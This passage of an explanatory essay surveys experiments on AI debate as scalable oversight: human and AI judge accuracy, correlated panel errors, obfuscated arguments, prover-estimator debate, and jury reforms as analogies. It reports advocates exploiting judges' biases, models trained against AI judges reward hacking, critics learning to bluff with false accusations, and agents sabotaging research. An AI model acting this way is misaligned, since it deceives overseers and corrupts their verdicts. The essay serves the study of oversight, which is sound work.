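Suppose 30 per cent of transcripts are misleading. An individual accuracy of 61.3 per cent then means that a judge reads the transcript correctly about 78 per cent of the time. Voting improves the reading but can't repair the transcripts:

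| Number of judges | Independent errors | 30% of transcripts misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 3 | 67% | 65% |
| 7 | 73% | 68% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 70% |

The 30 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many of these transcripts would mislead an ideal reader. But the model suggests that a panel should do better if each judge sees a different debate on the same question. Khan's group did this when it pooled verdicts on the story questions, and got good results. New debates protect against a single bad performance, but they won't help if the advocate for the truth lacks the decisive fact every time.

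Judges can also share misconceptions they held before the debate. In the 36 groups where most members began with the correct general belief, the majority was right 83 per cent of the time after the debate, compared with 42 per cent in the 36 groups where most began with the mistaken one. If a misconception is so common that most panels have a majority who hold it, voting will often reproduce it.

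### Talking it over

The 127 people in the first discussion condition next joined online chats, each with two to four judges and a neutral coordinator. They talked for three to ten minutes, then gave another verdict. Accuracy was 63.0 per cent before they talked and 62.2 per cent afterwards. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

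The other 105 each had a discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each answer, without being told what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which could be due to chance, and their confidence rose by five points.

Discussion made the judges more confident but not more accurate. This is less surprising given that they had all read the same 600 words or so and couldn't look anything up, so discussion could add new facts only if somebody happened to know one. Agreement from others may still have felt like confirmation. The result doesn't show that longer discussion is useless, since a few minutes of typing is very different from a jury's deliberation, but it does suggest collecting verdicts before judges talk.

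### Keeping only the confident verdicts

A developer could choose to act only on the more confident verdicts. Carro and colleagues measured accuracy when only verdicts above a confidence threshold counted. With a threshold of 75, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 74.0 per cent. With a threshold of 85, it was 75.0 per cent, but only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts remained.

Of every 1,000 verdicts, the stricter threshold would keep 276, of which 207 would be right and 69 wrong. It would leave the other 724 questions undecided. Judges had been right on about 406 of those, so the threshold would discard two-thirds of all the correct verdicts.

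Raising the confidence threshold from 75 to 85 improved accuracy by only one point, which could be noise because only about 60 verdicts met the stricter threshold. A quarter of the most confident judges were wrong, so we can't assume that a high enough threshold will achieve any desired accuracy. The threshold of 75 worked much better in Khan's story debates, where accuracy was 94 per cent, but those judges had verified quotations.

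Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what happens to the undecided cases. If a developer can send them to more judges or to specialists, the filter is a sensible way to save those people's time. If the developer just drops them from training, the model will get the least feedback on the questions people are least sure about, which may well be the ones that most need supervision. Filtering would also be risky after a consultancy, where confidence rose by 16 points but accuracy didn't rise.

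### AI judges and their panels

It would be much cheaper to use AI judges, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from them on the same questions. The models already knew most of the answers, which left less room for improvement, and debate often made them worse:

| AI judge | Right before a debate | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
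| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. The small models did poorly partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Gemma was right 68 per cent of the time when the true case came first and 27 per cent when the same case came second. If a developer used such a judge without swapping the order, the results would mostly reflect which argument came first.

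To make the AI judges more like people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some of them to believe the false general statement. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent, while a consultancy raised it from 11 to 21. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4 to 20 per cent. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers had also told the judges to rely on the assigned belief and the arguments and to ignore their general knowledge, so a judge that kept its false belief may just have been following instructions.

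The same problem affects the AI panels, but their discussions are still informative. In panels made up of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. Minority judges with the correct general belief gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time, while those with the false belief gave up a wrong one 18 per cent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that this difference could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, it was not statistically significant, and the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more strictly.

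In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found a similar tendency when AI models discussed questions without assigned beliefs. The models often changed correct answers to incorrect ones, and accuracy could fall even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

Mixed panels did better. When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five different models and gave them varied personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, while uniform panels of seven slipped from 51 to 48. Because the models and the personas changed together, we can't tell which of them helped. Size alone did nothing reliable, as panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. (Some researchers also hope that varied panels will be harder for a trained advocate to exploit, which this experiment didn't test.)

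Using models from different companies may not provide much independence, though. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The correction for repeated judgements used above for the COVID-19 debates also works for panels, and gives

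$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes from nine judges. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only about 2.6. Majority voting was right 72 per cent of the time, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94, and the best single model scored 71.8 per cent by itself. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies.

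Kohli treated the human majority as correct, so some of these shared errors may be shared readings of an ambiguous sentence. But a second test, on questions with fixed answers, gave almost the same result. Two other papers report similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best panel of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points at three times the cost, and that judges who discussed their answers were less accurate than the strongest of them alone.

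Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of AI judges, with ten people worth between four and six independent votes. If that holds for debates, adding human judges will help more than adding AI judges, though far less than if their votes were fully independent. But the estimate comes from people labelling pairs of sentences on their own, and people who have read the same two skilled advocates may make more similar mistakes.

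## When advocates are trained to win the judge's vote

Most of the AI advocates in these experiments argued well because researchers had told them to. The original debate proposal calls for training advocates on their judges' verdicts, but nobody had trained these advocates that way. Such training rewards any argument that wins. If judges regularly make some mistake, the model will gradually favour arguments that cause it, even if nobody intends this. We therefore can't infer from the 88 per cent accuracy of Khan's judges how they would do against advocates that had learned from thousands of their verdicts.

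### Random and systematic errors

The harm from training advocates this way depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. Imagine two judges who each decide 80 per cent of disputes correctly. One loses concentration at random and gets a fifth of disputes wrong, whatever the subject. The other is wrong whenever the answer depends on comparing two percentages, which is the case in a fifth of disputes, and right the rest of the time.

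| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, ordinary disputes | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of five judges of the same kind | 94% | 80% |
| One judge, after advocates learn to turn half of the other disputes into disputes about percentages | 80% | 40% |

An advocate has nothing to learn from random errors. A false case wins one time in five however the advocate argues it, while a true case wins four times in five, so over many debates honesty pays better. With the other judge, a false case about percentages wins every time, and training will make such cases more common. A test on ordinary disputes before training would give both judges the same score. (The 40 per cent is pessimistic for a debate, because an honest opponent would try to steer the dispute back.)

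People make systematic errors even when they hear both sides. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and chose between two suspects. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for instance by adding jargon or making them longer, while keeping to the facts of the story. They did this equally for advocates accusing the culprit and advocates accusing an innocent person. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 points, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points. Only 30 per cent of readers could say afterwards which side had the biased speeches.

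Liu and colleagues didn't train the advocates, but they kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so the effect may be larger than that of a typical rewrite. They also report that people were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This evidence is weaker because there were only four stories and each kept the same order throughout, so the gap may only reflect two of the stories being easier.

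Both advocates can exploit a judge's weakness for length or jargon. If both do, the effects may roughly cancel out, which wastes the judge's time without necessarily favouring the lie. An error about the subject that the judge can't spot is more dangerous, because it helps only the side whose case depends on it.

### Debates between people at OpenAI

In 2019 a team at OpenAI looked for weaknesses of this kind by having people play the advocates. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. The team wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, so they aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates, in which people could write what they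 liked, didn't work reliably even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

Dishonest debaters mostly escaped by ignoring awkward questions or claiming not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. Sometimes a dishonest debater broke the problem into statements that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater set out a few short claims, the opponent objected to one of them, and the next round was only about that objection. The judge's ruling on the last and narrowest claim decided the whole debate.

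The stricter rules also exposed the problem of ambiguity. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. If the air escapes, the water level stays practically the same, because the iceberg still weighs about the same and so pushes aside the same amount of water. A dishonest debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

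If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill, because the air no longer takes up space below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could use the first meaning when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the second when the opponent attacked the conclusion. Explaining this to a judge in 250 characters was hard and often didn't work.

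The team added cross-examination to prevent this evasion. The honest debater can question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made the statement, so the copy has no information about which part will be attacked. If the copy says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion, and if it says the term includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim about displacement. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

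Copying an AI model is easy, but human debaters had to imitate cross-examination, for example by going back and replaying the debate from an earlier point. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in practice. They also proved that it extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are far too long for anyone to read. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find a flaw in an argument of any length.

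### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters can't always find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that dishonest debaters could often build an "obfuscated argument", which reaches a false conclusion through so many steps that neither side knows which step is wrong. The honest debater may be certain, for other reasons, that the conclusion is false, but can't show the judge where the mistake is.

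Their simplest illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that such a number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because the range where its smaller factor would have to be has no factor in its lower half and none in its upper half. One of the claims about the halves must be false. In the dispute about how many primes lie below a million, the honest debater could count the primes in each half, but finding out which claim is false here would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do.

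The honest debater has to guess which half of the range contains a factor. After ten rounds of halving, the chance of having guessed right every time is 1 in 1,024. After a wrong guess, the debate ends on a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge might see that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They had more trouble with physics. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that the jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she couldn't find the flaw in her own argument for the wrong answer.

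Spot checks help little. If one step in a thousand of a dishonest argument is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the argument passes 98 per cent of the time, while an honest argument of the same length always passes. A judge who trusts any argument without a demonstrated flaw will accept the dishonest one. But a judge who distrusts all long arguments will reject many honest experts, because an expert who relies on experience and advanced concepts may need a very long argument to justify the same conclusion to a layperson.

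Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is short enough for the debaters to find its flaws, or robust enough to still hold despite a few mistakes. They based this on theory and their own trials, but did not measure how often obfuscated arguments fooled judges.

### Asking for probabilities

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a method called prover-estimator debate to get round the problem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then chooses the claim whose estimate seems furthest off, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a claim simple enough to check. If one claim in a thousand is false and the estimator can't tell which, it can honestly give each a 99.9 per cent probability of being true.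 An honest AI therefore no longer needs far more computing power than a dishonest opponent.

The guarantee that honest arguments succeed requires a condition called stability. According to the summary in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, this roughly means that an argument shouldn't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities. Suppose a conclusion is true only if 1,000 independent steps are all true. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37 per cent chance. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance, the conclusion has a 90 per cent chance. An estimator that can't distinguish 99.9 from 99.99 per cent can't determine whether the conclusion is likely to be true. Several independent lines of evidence would make the argument more stable, because a mistake in one would matter less.

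The summary describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without it, the method may fail to establish a true answer, but an advocate still gains nothing by lying. The theory also assumes that the final check is correct, so a judge with a blind spot remains a problem.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small AI models to play this game on the QuALITY story questions, with stronger AI models doing the final checks. The estimator's probabilities did not improve steadily, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou don't think these results refute the theory. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training failed before they could test the method on obfuscated arguments.

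### Training against AI judges

Training an AI to convince another AI is much cheaper than training it on human verdicts, and several researchers have now done this with more capable models. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) first trained small models without an opponent to solve school mathematics problems, rewarding them when an AI judge marked their answers correct. The table gives the smallest model's results on new problems before and after 150 rounds of training.

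| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The weakest judge ended up accepting everything, even though almost all the answers were wrong. Better judges limited the damage but didn't make the model more accurate. The judges may not be the reason it didn't improve, because this model also made no clear progress when Wang rewarded it directly for correct answers. A somewhat larger model did improve with that reward, but not with any of the judges.

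In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent prevents this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Each reward was the average of eight verdicts from the judge, which reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

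Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Rewarding correct answers directly gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on questions with no known answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and training should stop. But some of the stability may have come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems.

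They also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately before its verdict and had to explain it in fewer than 50 words. A single criticism protected this judge less well than the normal one. When the solver could also reply to the critic, accuracy came close to the normal judge's level with one criticism. In earlier tests, the extra reply hadn't helped the normal judge. So extra rounds may help most when a judge can't work out the answer alone, which is encouraging for lay judges.

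With the weaker judge, however, the critic learned to bluff and make false accusations, and the solver responded with more forceful language. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because the critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected the solution. Without a word limit, the critic soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but also left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way.

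Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both can happen because a solver can still learn from a judge that rejects many correct solutions, as long as the judge rejects wrong ones more often. The model's answers then improve even as the verdicts become less reliable. A developer who only wants a better problem-solver might accept that, but anyone relying on the verdicts could not. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's model could already solve most of the problems, which may help explain why the two experiments had different results.

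None of these experiments trained advocates against human judges. People might notice a trick after seeing it a few times, which a fixed judge model can't do. They also get tired, and they have opinions and loyalties that aren't needed to judge mathematics. Khan's experiments suggested that people and AI judges are persuaded by different things, so a word limit that protects Gemini may be too loose or needlessly tight for a person. Training also takes far more verdicts than people could easily provide, so a developer would probably train a model to imitate human judges. The advocates could then exploit both the human mistakes that model had copied and its own.

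### Juries and the study of human error

Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that a debate between equally matched AI systems is still vulnerable if the judge makes systematic errors, because the debaters can steer the argument towards points the judge tends to get wrong. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Voudouris proposes a partial remedy called "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge instead of one. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols: A call for solutions* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses the same problem.

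As with the voting panels, the benefit depends on the jurors making different mistakes. Suppose each of three jurors has a blind spot covering 20 per cent of questions. If all three have the same blind spot, the majority is wrong on that 20 per cent. If their blind spots are unrelated, two or more jurors will be wrong together on only about 10 per cent of questions, though a trained advocate could still learn to steer debates towards those questions.

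A jury can be less accurate than a single juror when its members share a bias. If each juror has only a 40 per cent chance of being right on some kind of question, a majority vote will be right 35 per cent of the time with three jurors and 25 per cent with eleven, even if their remaining errors are independent. Choosing jurors with different backgrounds may help, but only if their errors also differ. More sophisticated ways of counting votes may not solve the problem. Kohli tried several on panels of AI judges, and they recovered at most 11 per cent of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers.

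Human error also matters to UK AISI because it could undermine a larger argument for safety. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company might argue that an AI agent doing its research won't sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. In UK AISI's summary, one of the four main claims is that an agent that does well at debate is mostly honest. That claim depends on good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments. If advocates can win by exploiting people's mistakes, success in debate is no longer evidence of honesty.

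Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, calls systematic human bias a big issue and wants more research on it. He gives the example of organisations that plan to use scalable oversight on AI systems doing safety research. People like to believe that a new safety scheme will work, so an AI system could win their approval by proposing schemes that merely look promising.

Researchers may not need to find every blind spot. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests designing debates that still work as long as people are wrong on only a small share of questions, even if nobody knows which ones. In one version, the opponent can change some of the judge's answers, so an advocate needs a case that would hold up despite those errors.

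It is hard to know how large the share is. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that experiments can't establish it for questions with no known answers. Researchers can test people on questions with known answers, but an error rate of 1 per cent on those could hide a kind of question that people almost always get wrong. Training would reward advocates for finding that kind of question.

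## Court procedures that help jurors

Courts can't retrain advocates, so they have mostly tried to help jurors make fewer mistakes. In 1993 Michael Dann, a trial judge in Arizona, argued that a trial should work more like a good class. Traditionally, jurors couldn't take notes or question witnesses, and they heard the law only at the end of the trial. Dann wanted to let them do both and to teach them the law at the start. Many American courts now allow some of these changes, and researchers have tested several of them.

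Few of these tests involved AI. The claims below about how a procedure would work with AI advocates are inferences unless they cite an AI experiment.

### Four aids in one trial

Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, tested four aids for jurors using the same case. They recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware, and formed 60 juries of eight. Each jury watched a roughly hour-long video of a bank robbery trial. The robber had dropped a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. This kind of DNA passes only from mother to child, so relatives in the same maternal line share it, and other people sometimes match by chance.

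The prosecution's expert said that about 6 men in the area could have left the hairs, not counting the defendant's maternal relatives. The defence's expert said 57, because she included men whose mitochondrial DNA differed from that in the hairs at a single point. The laboratory doesn't rule out such men, since mitochondrial DNA can vary slightly within one person's body.

Ten juries had no help. The others could take notes, and most also had the right to send in questions, a checklist that led them through the DNA evidence step by step, or a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Jurors answered eight factual questions before and after deliberating.

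| Help given | Correct answers out of 8, before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

None of the aids made jurors score significantly better than jurors with no aids. Even those with all four scored only 0.37 of a question higher. Jurors with the checklist, the notebook or all four aids scored significantly higher than those with notes alone, and Dann and colleagues conclude that these aids may have a modest benefit. But jurors with notes alone scored a third of a question lower than those with no aids. That difference could easily be due to chance, and comparing the other groups with an unusually low score makes them look better.

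Jurors who said they had used the checklist or notebook also scored higher than those who hadn't, though they may have been more conscientious. Most jurors said they had looked at the checklist, but only two of the 20 juries that had one tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway.

A checklist might help more in an AI debate, where a skilled advocate can draw attention away from the decisive point. In court, the judge and both sides' lawyers decide what goes into a juror's notebook. In an AI debate, the checklist would have to come from someone other than the advocates, because an AI trained to win would have a strong incentive to leave out questions that hurt its case.

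### Notes

Two experiments in real trials found no better recall among jurors who could take notes, although notes should help jurors remember a long trial. Heuer and Penrod report this result in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996). They ran the first experiment in 67 Wisconsin trials, deciding at random whether jurors could take notes and whether they could ask questions (*Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, 1988). The second did the same in 75 civil and 85 criminal trials around the country (*Trial Complexity*, 1994). Note taking didn't cause the harms people had feared either. The notes were accurate and didn't distract jurors, and the jurors who took them didn't dominate the discussion.

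These experiments might have missed a real improvement, because every jury heard a different case and much of the evidence was jurors' own reports. Taking notes helped more in some experiments where everyone watched the same trial and then took a test. In *Notetaking Can Aid Juror Recall*, Rosenhan, Eisner and Robinson showed 144 students a 75-minute fraud trial, and the note-takers remembered somewhat more. Lynne ForsterLee and Irwin Horowitz found that adults who took notes were better at recognising facts from a trial and at rejecting statements nobody had made.

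Taking notes could help the judge of an AI debate keep track of which objections an advocate has left unanswered, which the judges in OpenAI's early debates struggled to do. Notes would do little to help a judge who reads the debate remember what was said, because that judge already has a transcript. Note-taking also suits witnesses who speak at human speed, and an AI that makes 37 factual claims in one conversation could leave the judge with a long list and no time to check it.

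### Questions

Letting jurors question witnesses should fill the gaps that the lawyers leave. Jurors used this right sparingly. According to The Jury Expert, a magazine for trial consultants, they asked an average of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial in Heuer and Penrod's experiments, or less than one an hour. Heuer and Penrod conclude that questions helped jurors understand the evidence and eased their doubts about it, but did not help get to the truth. (In Dann's account of the larger experiment, the jurors themselves thought that questions did help with this.)

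In the robbery trial, only 22 per cent of the jurors who could ask a question did so. Most of the others said they did not need to. People with more training in mathematics and science were more likely to ask, so the procedure did less for those with less training, who probably needed it more.

Some jurors also accepted a bad argument without seeing anything to ask about. The prosecutor told them they could ignore the defence expert's point about near matches, because the defendant's DNA showed no variation. This was wrong because the dispute was about how many other men could have left the hairs. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) report that about two-thirds of jurors answered this correctly after deliberating. But in recordings of the deliberations, several jurors repeated the prosecutor's claim, and one agreed that "it kind of washes away a lot of the defense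 case".

Experiments with AI advocates have been no more encouraging. Khan's judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, and Carro's judges could question a lone consultant but became no more accurate. Jurors also have some protection that these judges lacked, because witnesses answer under oath and the other side can respond. In the robbery trial, outside DNA specialists answered the questions instead of the two experts. An AI consultant answers questions about its own case, and the judge may have no way to tell an honest answer from an evasive one.

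### Tutorials on the science

Jurors' education predicted their understanding of the DNA evidence much better than any of the four aids did. Hans and colleagues therefore suggest giving jurors a short course in the relevant science before they hear the experts. Judges in patent cases routinely get such tutorials, usually arranged by the parties.

There is some evidence that this can work. Hans describes a small study of a video about the patent system made by the research and training agency of the American federal courts. Viewers knew much more after watching it, though some patent lawyers objected that it was biased towards the patent office. The video taught how patents work in general, not the science in dispute, and knowing more may not lead jurors to the right verdict more often.

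A tutorial could well change verdicts, though. In the robbery trial, jurors who could say nothing correct about mitochondrial DNA put the chance that the defendant was the robber at 55 per cent on average, while those who made at least two correct statements put it at 74 per cent. The case was fictional, so we can't tell which group was closer to the truth. Better-educated jurors may also favour the prosecution for reasons other than their knowledge of DNA. Knowledge doesn't remove bias. In research on climate change that Hans cites, people who knew more about science were more biased in assessing the evidence.

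Tutorials may be more valuable with AI advocates than with human ones, because they can correct a mistake that all the judges share. If every judge misreads comparisons between percentages, adding more judges won't help, but a lesson on percentages might. Tutorials can correct only mistakes that someone has already noticed, and an advocate in training would then look for mistakes the lessons don't cover. The lesson's author must also have no stake in the answer, which rules out the advocates and perhaps other copies of the same model.

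### Opposing experts

American courts rely on opposing experts to expose bad science. An opposing expert can make jurors better at telling good research from bad, or can make them doubt all of it. Suppose jurors believe a sound expert 70 per cent of the time and a flawed one 50 per cent of the time, a truth advantage of 20 points. If an opposing expert lowers these figures to 65 and 25 per cent, the advantage doubles to 40 points. If the figures fall to 50 and 30 per cent, the advantage is still 20 points, and jurors have become more suspicious without getting better at telling sound experts from flawed ones.

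Levett and Kovera found the second pattern in their experiment. The first expert testified for the defence, and jurors who also heard the opposing expert convicted more often. Jurors could tell good research from bad to some extent, but hearing the opposing expert didn't make them better at it. Levett notes in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* that even an opposing expert who directly addresses the other expert's methods may not help jurors judge whether the research is valid. Cross-examination didn't help in an earlier experiment with students, but it did help mock jurors in a study by Salerno and colleagues when a lawyer exposed flaws in the weaker research.

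Jurors learn little from an objection if the other side would have objected anyway. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* cites research in which 95 per cent of lawyers said they would ask the court to exclude the other side's expert. The validity of the science made no difference to them. An AI advocate with an assigned side behaves in the same way, so a judge learns nothing from the objection itself and has to assess its content.

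But AI opponents have done better than these results suggest. In the COVID-19 debates, adding an opponent weakened false cases much more than true ones. This may be because the debaters answered each other over three rounds. In court, opposing experts may testify days or weeks apart, which makes it harder to compare what they said. The law professor Shari Seidman Diamond has suggested having them testify one after the other, which is how debates already work.

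### An expert appointed by the court

A court can also appoint an expert who works for neither side. This should give jurors an explanation they can trust without having to work out who is misleading them. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) described both this idea and juror tutorials as "ripe for evaluation". The outside specialists in the robbery trial played a similar role by answering jurors' questions. Their answers didn't improve average scores, but few jurors asked any questions.

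A neutral AI would be easy to add to a debate, but it might not be independent of the advocates. Kohli's AI judges had many errors in common, and a neutral model could easily share the advocates' mistakes. Judges might also defer to the neutral model. The procedure would then amount to an open consultancy, and the verdict would be only as reliable as that model.

### Deliberation

Group discussion should let jurors pool what each of them noticed or already knew. In the robbery trial, the average score rose from 5.6 to 5.8 out of 8 after deliberation. The gain was small but statistically significant, and jurors with less education benefited most. Some of the gain may have come from answering the same questions twice, since no group retook the test without deliberating.

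The discussions did correct some mistakes. The experimenters had given the defendant a half-brother living nearby as a false lead. The two men had different mothers, so they wouldn't share mitochondrial DNA. Neither lawyer pointed this out, but nearly every jury discussed the half-brother, and jurors often explained to one another why he couldn't be the source. After deliberation, 90 per cent of jurors got this right.

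Discussion can also draw attention to evidence jurors had neglected. Martin and Moore (2018), in *Study of Juror Judgments*, describe an experiment by Nicholas Schweitzer in which the possibility of evidence in the defendant's favour had little influence on jurors at first but more as they deliberated. Discussion can spread errors too. *Misinformation encountered during a simulated jury deliberation can distort jurors' memory* reports that this misinformation can also bias verdicts, though its jurors didn't deliberate face to face.

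The verdicts in the robbery trial are more worrying than the test scores. All 60 juries watched the same video, yet 26 acquitted, 20 convicted and 14 couldn't agree. Two of the unanimous juries picked at random would have reached the same verdict only about half the time. The experimenters had deliberately made the rest of the evidence ambiguous, so this split isn't typical of real trials, but it shows that a unanimous verdict can depend heavily on who is on the jury.

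Diamond found that the most knowledgeable jurors tended to be the most influential in real Arizona juries, though they don't necessarily lead the discussion. In the robbery trial, the presiding jurors had somewhat more scientific training than the rest, but they were also richer and disproportionately male, and some of them dominated the discussion.

Discussion didn't make Carro's judges more accurate, but they had all just read the same short debate. Jurors who sit through an hour of testimony may each miss different things and so have more to tell one another. Discussion may therefore help more after a long, complicated debate.

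Letting judges talk to each other also requires keeping the advocates out of the conversation. This is easy with a locked jury room but harder in an online chat, where participants may not know that they are talking to AI models, as in one of Carro's conditions.

Arizona lets jurors in civil trials discuss the evidence before the trial ends. *Speaking Rights* argues that this lets them test their first impressions against what the group knows, and gives them an alternative to forbidden conversations with friends and family. Dann and colleagues considered early discussion one of the more controversial reforms and left it out of their experiment. Jurors may settle on a story before they have heard the other side. In an AI debate, it would be safer to delay discussion until both advocates have answered each other.

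### Two advocates or one investigator

In many European countries, the court leads the investigation. Lawyers call this system inquisitorial. They call the American system, which relies on two opposing sides, adversarial. An AI debate resembles the adversarial system, while a single AI that studies a question and reports its conclusion is closer to the inquisitorial one.

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments comparing evidence presented by two opposing advocates with evidence presented by one neutral person. In one, people who had been led to expect that a defendant was guilty were less influenced by that expectation when they heard from two advocates. In another, law students acted as investigators, and those representing a client searched harder when the early facts went against that client. The evidence they presented therefore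 made the weaker side look stronger than it was. Opposing advocates may reduce the effect of a judge's bias but make a one-sided question look more balanced than it is. AI debaters with assigned sides could have the same effect, because one of them always makes the best case it can for the wrong answer.

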